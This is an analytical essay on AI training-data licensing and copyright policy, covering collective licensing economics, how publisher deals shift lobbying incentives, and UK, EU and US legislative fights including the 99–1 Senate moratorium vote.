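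Such a licence would pay the seven publishers that get nothing in the example, and no developer could divide them. But owners would lose any power to impose conditions. A songwriter couldn't keep her work out of a generator, and Disney couldn't have insisted on its list of forbidden situations. Wolters Kluwer distinguishes this kind of licence from compulsory collective management, in which owners must act through a society but the society can still refuse a licence.

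International copyright law may also be an obstacle. The Berne Convention allows exceptions to copyright only in "certain special cases" that don't conflict with the normal sale of the work or unreasonably harm its owner. A licence that covered only copying for training might pass this test, but developers would still risk lawsuits when a model reproduced a passage in its answers. Wolters Kluwer argues that a licence broad enough to remove that risk would probably fail the test.

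A regulator would then have to set a price. *Market Design for AI* (2026) notes that this is easier while people still buy the works for other reasons, since the regulator can start from what readers pay. If AI training became the main use for new writing, no such market price would exist. Dividing the money would also be difficult, because the distributor would have to know which works were original and of lasting value.

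Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, has questioned whether collective licensing for training is feasible. Luo and colleagues cite her 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and she had raised objections earlier in the *UCLA Law Review*. Stephens, who favours licensing, complains in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI* that Samuelson found just about every objection imaginable. Sag also thinks collective payment schemes can't work at the scale of the internet, including the one Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed in 2024, which would combine an opt-out with a levy on AI companies.

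Payments from a shared fund could be small, which helps to explain the doubts. Suppose AI developers paid $1 billion a year into a fund, and the fund divided it equally among the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. A million tokens would earn about $67. A novel of 100,000 words would earn its owner around $9 a year, and sending $9 each to millions of authors could cost more than the payments themselves. A newspaper with two million articles of 1,000 tokens each would earn about $133,000, far below the $50 million a year that News Corp may get from OpenAI, so large publishers would leave the fund if they could opt out.

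Supporters of licensing reply that developers don't need permission from everyone who has posted online. If only professionally published works counted, there would be a manageable number of owners and each payment would be larger. If the money were split over a hundredth as many tokens, the novel would earn about $900. But somebody would have to decide what counts as professional, and photographers, bloggers and Reddit users would probably object.

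Even then, the money might not reach the people who made the works. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposal that compares levies on AI companies with a residual right to payment that authors would keep after signing away their copyright. Without such a measure, a collective that pays rights holders would send most of the income from journal articles to publishers such as Wiley.

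Retrieval avoids some of these difficulties because a developer can log which articles went into an answer. A collective can then divide the money by use, as the ILC intends to do and ProRata already does. ProRata shares half of its advertising revenue among the publishers whose work contributed to each answer. A small publisher gets paid only when somebody asks about its subject, but the collective doesn't have to value every page on the web.

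## What do these deals do to alliances over AI regulation?

Bargaining laws, statutory licences and levies all require legislation, so suppliers need political allies as well as contracts. Actors' unions, privacy groups and people worried about dangerous AI systems also want rules for AI developers, though not always the same ones. A deal with a developer can change which rules a supplier wants.

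The table gives a judgement of who would gain from five proposed rules, based on each party's commercial interests rather than its public statements. Safety testing means requiring developers to check their most capable models for dangerous abilities. Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it.

| Rule | Firms with deals | Firms without deals | Individual creators | Large developers | Small or open-weight developers |
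| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent before training | Gain, because developers must renew | Gain a chance to sell | Gain control if they own their rights | Lose, but can afford licences | Lose most |
| Disclosure of training data | Gain a way to check their contracts | Gain evidence for lawsuits | Gain, by learning who used their work | Lose, through more lawsuits | Lose, unless they already publish their data |
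| Statutory licence | Lose if the official price is below theirs | Gain income | Gain income but lose the right to refuse | Pay more but gain legal certainty | Gain the same access as large developers |
| Labelling of AI output | Gain, except where they use AI themselves | Gain, with the same exception | Gain | Lose a little | Lose more, since users can remove labels from open models |
| Safety testing of advanced models | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect on their work | Lose time and money | Mostly exempt if the rule covers only the largest models |

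Almost everyone who owns creative work would gain from consent and disclosure rules, so they can easily campaign together for those rules. A statutory licence divides them, because it would pay publishers that have no deals but could undercut those that do. Suppliers have no commercial reason to take a side on safety testing.

Responses to a British consultation broadly fit this pattern. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the creative industries strongly supported mandatory disclosure, while technology companies wanted general, industry-led commitments. Both sides largely accepted labelling AI-generated content. Many respondents opposed a law intervening in the licensing market, although some worried that licensing would benefit large organisations more than individuals.

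### What a deal does to a firm's lobbying

Suppose a consent law would bring a publisher $20 million a year for five years, or $100 million in all. If $600,000 of lobbying would make the law one percentage point more likely, that lobbying is worth $1 million to the publisher, which should pay for it. Now suppose a developer offers the publisher $15 million a year for the same five years. Once the publisher signs, the law would add only $5 million a year, or $25 million in all. The same lobbying is then worth $250,000, less than it costs, so the publisher should stop.

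By signing a deal with a large publisher, the developer has removed an opponent that the remaining publishers may not be able to replace. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that groups with a few large members organise more easily than groups with many small ones, because a large member may gain enough to pay for a campaign alone. If a one-point improvement were worth $1 million to a large publisher, it would be worth only $10,000 to a publisher a hundredth of the size.

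A deal gives a publisher more reason to lobby against a law that would weaken copyright. Suppose the publisher's contract is due for renewal, and a new exception would let the developer train for free. The publisher would lose $75 million over the next five years, so making the exception one percentage point less likely is worth $750,000. The same lobbying is worth only $150,000 to a publisher with a one in five chance of getting such a contract. Deals should therefore make suppliers less interested in new protections but more determined to keep the existing ones.

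### Could licensing costs protect large developers?

A developer that has paid for licences may want a law that makes its rivals pay too. If a useful set of licences costs $200 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would need ten times that revenue. If the law kept out start-ups that would have taken $300 million a year in profit from the large developer, the developer would be $100 million a year better off after paying for its licences. Large developers would gain more if the law covered only future training, because they could keep models they had already trained without permission.

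A fee set as a percentage of revenue, like Yahoo's, would lower this barrier for start-ups. Start-ups could also train on openly licensed text, though they would have less text to train on.

Licensing can currently put a start-up at a disadvantage. Ed Newton-Rex, formerly of Stability AI, runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), he said he knew of investors who had turned down AI companies because they licensed their training data and would have higher costs than competitors that didn't. Jurcys and Fenwick quote an investor in Suno who said he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had started with deals with record labels. A consent law that applied to everyone would remove this disadvantage, even if it made the whole market harder to enter.

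Large developers aren't lobbying for copyright rules that would burden their smaller rivals. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all asked for a broad copyright exception in evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, agreed and called British copyright law a "ceiling to our ambition". For now, the large companies evidently value free training data more than an advantage over smaller rivals. This could change if they lose in court and have to buy licences anyway.

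### Britain abandons its preferred exception

British law lets people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but only for non-commercial research. In a December 2024 consultation, the government said it preferred to allow commercial AI training unless the owner opted out. The other options were to leave the law alone, require licences in every case, or allow commercial training freely.

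The government received 11,520 responses, mostly from rights holders and the creative industries. Many repeated or built on template letters, so the total is a better measure of how well the campaign was organised than of public opinion. Most respondents rejected the opt-out. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked it, because they thought other countries' rules were less restrictive. Complete Music Update (2026) concluded that the compromise didn't work for either side.

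Newton-Rex gave the Lords committee practical reasons for opposing an opt-out system. He had run an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and fewer than 10% of the people who could opt out did so. Some missed the email, and others weren't sure what opting out would mean. He also composes choral music, and he can't opt out a recording that a choir makes and broadcasts without telling him.

While the consultation was open, Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed amendments to a data bill to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. More than 400 people from the creative industries signed a letter supporting her, while AI founders, investors and some academics signed a letter opposing her. Her disclosure rule didn't become law, but the final Act required the government to report on copyright and AI.

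The Lords committee's own report, published on March 6, 2026, recommended ruling out the opt-out exception, making disclosure mandatory and protecting people against AI copies of their voice or likeness. The committee pointed out that the creative industries contributed £124 billion to the economy in 2023 and employed 2.4 million people, while the AI sector contributed £11.8 billion in 2024 and employed 86,000. This comparison overstates the relative size of the creative industries, because their official definition includes much of the software business.

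Technology companies argued that strict copyright law drives investment away. Meta cited a study by the consultancy Europe Economics and the CCIA, a technology trade body. The study estimated that Britain would have attracted $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 with a commercial copyright exception and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one, but it didn't estimate the cost to creative businesses. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, a research body, found little evidence that copyright was the main reason AI companies based their operations elsewhere.

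On March 18 the government said it no longer preferred an opt-out, but creators have not won the new rules they asked for. In its reply to the committee, summarised in SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), the government agreed that commercial developers already need licences but made no commitment to new legislation. It worried that detailed disclosure could be expensive for small companies or push training overseas. In August it gave a similarly cautious answer to Phelan's petition for compulsory disclosure, *Protect creators' rights*, which had about 10,500 signatures.

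By October, it was unclear which minister was in charge. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs a Commons committee, asked who it was in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). She also asked when the government would start the consultation on digital replicas it had planned for the summer.

Even a successful defence against a copyright exception for AI may not last. Australia ruled one out in 2025, but IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports that leaked slides show officials there testing opt-outs a year later.

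### Data rules in Europe and the United States

A 2019 European Union directive already provides an opt-out, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) reports that the Lords committee heard these summaries were too general for an owner to tell whether a developer had used a particular work.

Members of the European Parliament have proposed shifting the burden of proof to AI developers. Under the approach Jurcys and Fenwick describe, the law would presume that a developer had used protected works, and the developer would need to open its records to show otherwise. This would help small publishers most, since they can't afford a long lawsuit to find out what a developer copied.

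The draft of the European Parliament's March 2026 resolution called for "full control" by rights holders over training, compensation for past unlawful use, labelling, and some form of right to one's identity, according to *Lords demand respect for copyright*, published by the London Freelance Branch of Britain's journalists' union. The resolution isn't binding, because only the European Commission can propose most EU laws.

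In the United States, senators from both parties have proposed similar rules. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make AI companies liable if they trained on works without explicit consent. Another bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer used their work, according to *Blackburn, Welch Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

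In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House sided with AI developers and said that training on copyrighted works is fair use, but it left the question to the courts and suggested that Congress consider voluntary licensing.

The NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness, has advanced further. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, according to a July report (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). OpenAI and Google's YouTube endorsed it the year before, along with record labels, film studios and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It doesn't require developers to buy training licences, which probably makes it easier for them to support.

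### Did firms change their position after signing?

The large suppliers have kept defending copyright in public. The *Financial Times* licensed its journalism to OpenAI in 2024 and the *Guardian* in 2025, and both helped found the SPUR coalition in 2026. In August 2025, fifteen months after News Corp signed its deal with OpenAI, News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, warned that removing intellectual property rights would damage America's creative advantage. He added that AI companies were profiting from President Trump's books. Robert Kyncl of Warner Music said that legislation still mattered even after Warner's settlement with Suno.

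According to Lewis Silkin, Britain's Publishers Association reported that its members were signing deals worth millions of pounds and argued that legal uncertainty put this income at risk.

These cases support the prediction that deals make firms more determined to defend existing copyright. They provide less evidence about whether firms lose interest in new protections, because a firm can publicly support disclosure without spending anything on it. Contracts could include a promise not to lobby, though none of the published terms include one. Nobody seems to have compared firms' lobbying budgets before and after they signed.

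Deals may also lead firms to oppose some proposals, such as a statutory price, that would help other suppliers. The British government didn't report whether the respondents who opposed intervention in the licensing market already had deals.

### When creators and employers disagree

Music companies and songwriters in Britain often campaign together in public. Shortly before the Lords report came out, the music publishers' trade body, the MPA, met policymakers alongside the Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters, and described their message as unified. Both want AI developers to pay for music, but they have less reason to agree on how to divide the money.

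The Lords committee suggested that the government consider equitable remuneration, a direct payment to creators for AI uses of their work. If AI developers' total payments stayed the same, publishers and labels would receive less.

Visual artists have a similar interest. Reema Selhi told the committee that DACS, the British collecting society for visual artists, had surveyed 1,000 artists and found that 84% would license their work if they were paid. When DACS approached image-generator companies, many wanted to wait for the outcome of the government's consultation. A collective licence would pay these artists, but a deal between a photo library and an AI company might not.

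The demand for "full control" in the European Parliament's draft covers press publishers, journalists and news editors. A freelance journalist who keeps the copyright could use that control against a publisher that wanted to license her articles, but a staff reporter whose employer owns the copyright probably couldn't.

Actors have disagreed with studios more openly, because studios may use AI to replace them. SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 partly over this. In 2024 it supported a California law that lets performers leave contracts whose vague wording might allow a studio to clone their voice or likeness, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws to protect actors against unauthorized use of AI*. Studios and actors can therefore both oppose unauthorised clones by AI companies but disagree about clones that studios want to make.

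### Nashville and the 99–1 vote

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. The ban threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against AI imitations of performers' voices that the Nashville music industry had championed.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected. PYMNTS noted that her opposition could have cost Republicans a crucial vote on the whole bill. Three other Republican senators eventually voted against the bill, and the vice-president had to break a tie.

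Blackburn accepted a compromise from Cruz that exempted state laws protecting children and creators. The privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out that the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. An AI company could have argued that the ELVIS Act's ban on voice cloning was such a burden, so the law might not have survived.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after striking it, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that she then co-sponsored the amendment to remove the ban, and that the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition to the ban, because Cruz himself voted for the amendment after the compromise failed.

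TIME (2025) attributes Blackburn's withdrawal from her agreement with Cruz mainly to criticism from campaigners for children's online safety. According to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, Cruz complained that the agreement had protected "the rights of creative artists" but that outside interests had opposed it. The music industry gave Blackburn, an influential Republican, a local reason to object, but other campaigners persuaded her to reject an offer aimed partly at the industry.

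It is unclear whether the record companies would have accepted that offer. After the vote, the head of their trade body, the RIAA (2025), praised Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell for protecting "artists and rightsholders". The Recording Academy, which represents music professionals, welcomed the result because states had led the way on deepfakes and protections for creators. Both groups gave reasons specific to their own industry, but the vote preserved every kind of state AI law, including rules on dangerous models. None of the three major labels had yet settled with Suno or Udio, so the vote doesn't show how a label acts after signing a deal.

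### Actors and California's safety bill

In 2024 actors campaigned for California's SB 1047, an AI bill that had little to do with entertainment. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to take precautions against catastrophes, and it covered only models that were very expensive to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

More than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians signed a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, according to Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*. They included J.J. Abrams, Mahershala Ali and Shonda Rhimes. SAG-AFTRA and feminist groups sent similar letters, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

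Newsom had just signed two bills on digital replicas that SAG-AFTRA had pushed for. The celebrities had already won the protection that most affected their own work, but they kept campaigning for SB 1047. They thanked him for the two bills and wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone", as quoted in a Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. The campaign shows that a creators' union can support a safety law, but none of the major studios that employ its members appears to have campaigned for the bill. Actors can campaign as citizens with their own views on dangerous AI, while the executives of a listed studio have to justify political spending to shareholders.

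### Trading state laws for a creators' law

After the Senate vote, the White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a single federal standard and creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Permanently overriding those laws would take an act of Congress.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited twice a year. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group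 thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House was also negotiating a different exchange, in which Congress would block state AI laws for three years and in return pass the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and age checks. Blackburn was leading work on the text.

This offer addressed her July 2025 complaint to the Senate that states had acted while Congress had failed to pass the NO FAKES Act. It also offered a bill to each of the two groups that had helped her defeat the ban, the music industry and child-safety campaigners. People who mainly wanted to keep state rules on dangerous models would get nothing from it. If it passed, the music industry would have less reason to help them, because a federal law could serve the same purpose as the ELVIS Act.

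The trade can also divide a digital-rights group from a record label when both want state laws to survive, because the label would accept the NO FAKES Act in exchange and the group may oppose it. Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for free speech and privacy online, argues in *Tell Congress* (2026) that the act would add to internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

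By September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models, but it would again override state laws. Safety campaigners would get something in return for losing those laws. The Recording Academy would have to decide whether the override left creators with enough protection, and a safety group might answer that question differently.

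### Are established firms useful allies?

Established firms have resources that most campaigners for AI oversight lack. Newspapers can publicise a dispute, and large publishers can pay for years of litigation. Copyright owners can also show that a developer copied their property, which gives them standing (the right to bring a case in court), while a safety group that fears future harm from a model usually lacks it. The record labels' lawsuit against Suno led the company to admit that it had trained on audio from YouTube.

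Some rules that copyright owners want could also help with other kinds of oversight. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Lords committee suggested that developers disclose their training data confidentially to a regulator, which could then tell owners who ask whether a model had used their work. If the law allowed it, the same records could help inspectors check whether a developer had trained on dangerous biological data.

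But copyright owners can also oppose changes that independent researchers need. Some witnesses asked the Lords committee to support a wider copyright exception for research. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, replied that limits on sharing research datasets were "a feature, not a bug", because they stop developers using research as a route to free training data. A researcher who wanted to publish the data behind an AI audit could face the same limits.

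News Corp and the *Guardian* have signed deals with AI developers and still support copyright protection, so the public record so far doesn't fit sceptics' expectation that established firms will stop helping their allies on AI regulation once developers pay them. Sceptics also expect these firms to care about little besides copyright, which fits the firms much better than the people who work for them. The clearest support for safety rules came from actors and their union, while the record companies helped in 2025 because a law they wanted was under threat.

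The record labels' help in keeping state AI safety laws matters most when one proposal threatens several groups at once, as the ten-year ban on state AI laws did. A developer or senator can then weaken the alliance by meeting the music industry's demands separately. Campaigners for those safety laws therefore have a better chance of getting the labels' help before Congress passes the NO FAKES Act than after.
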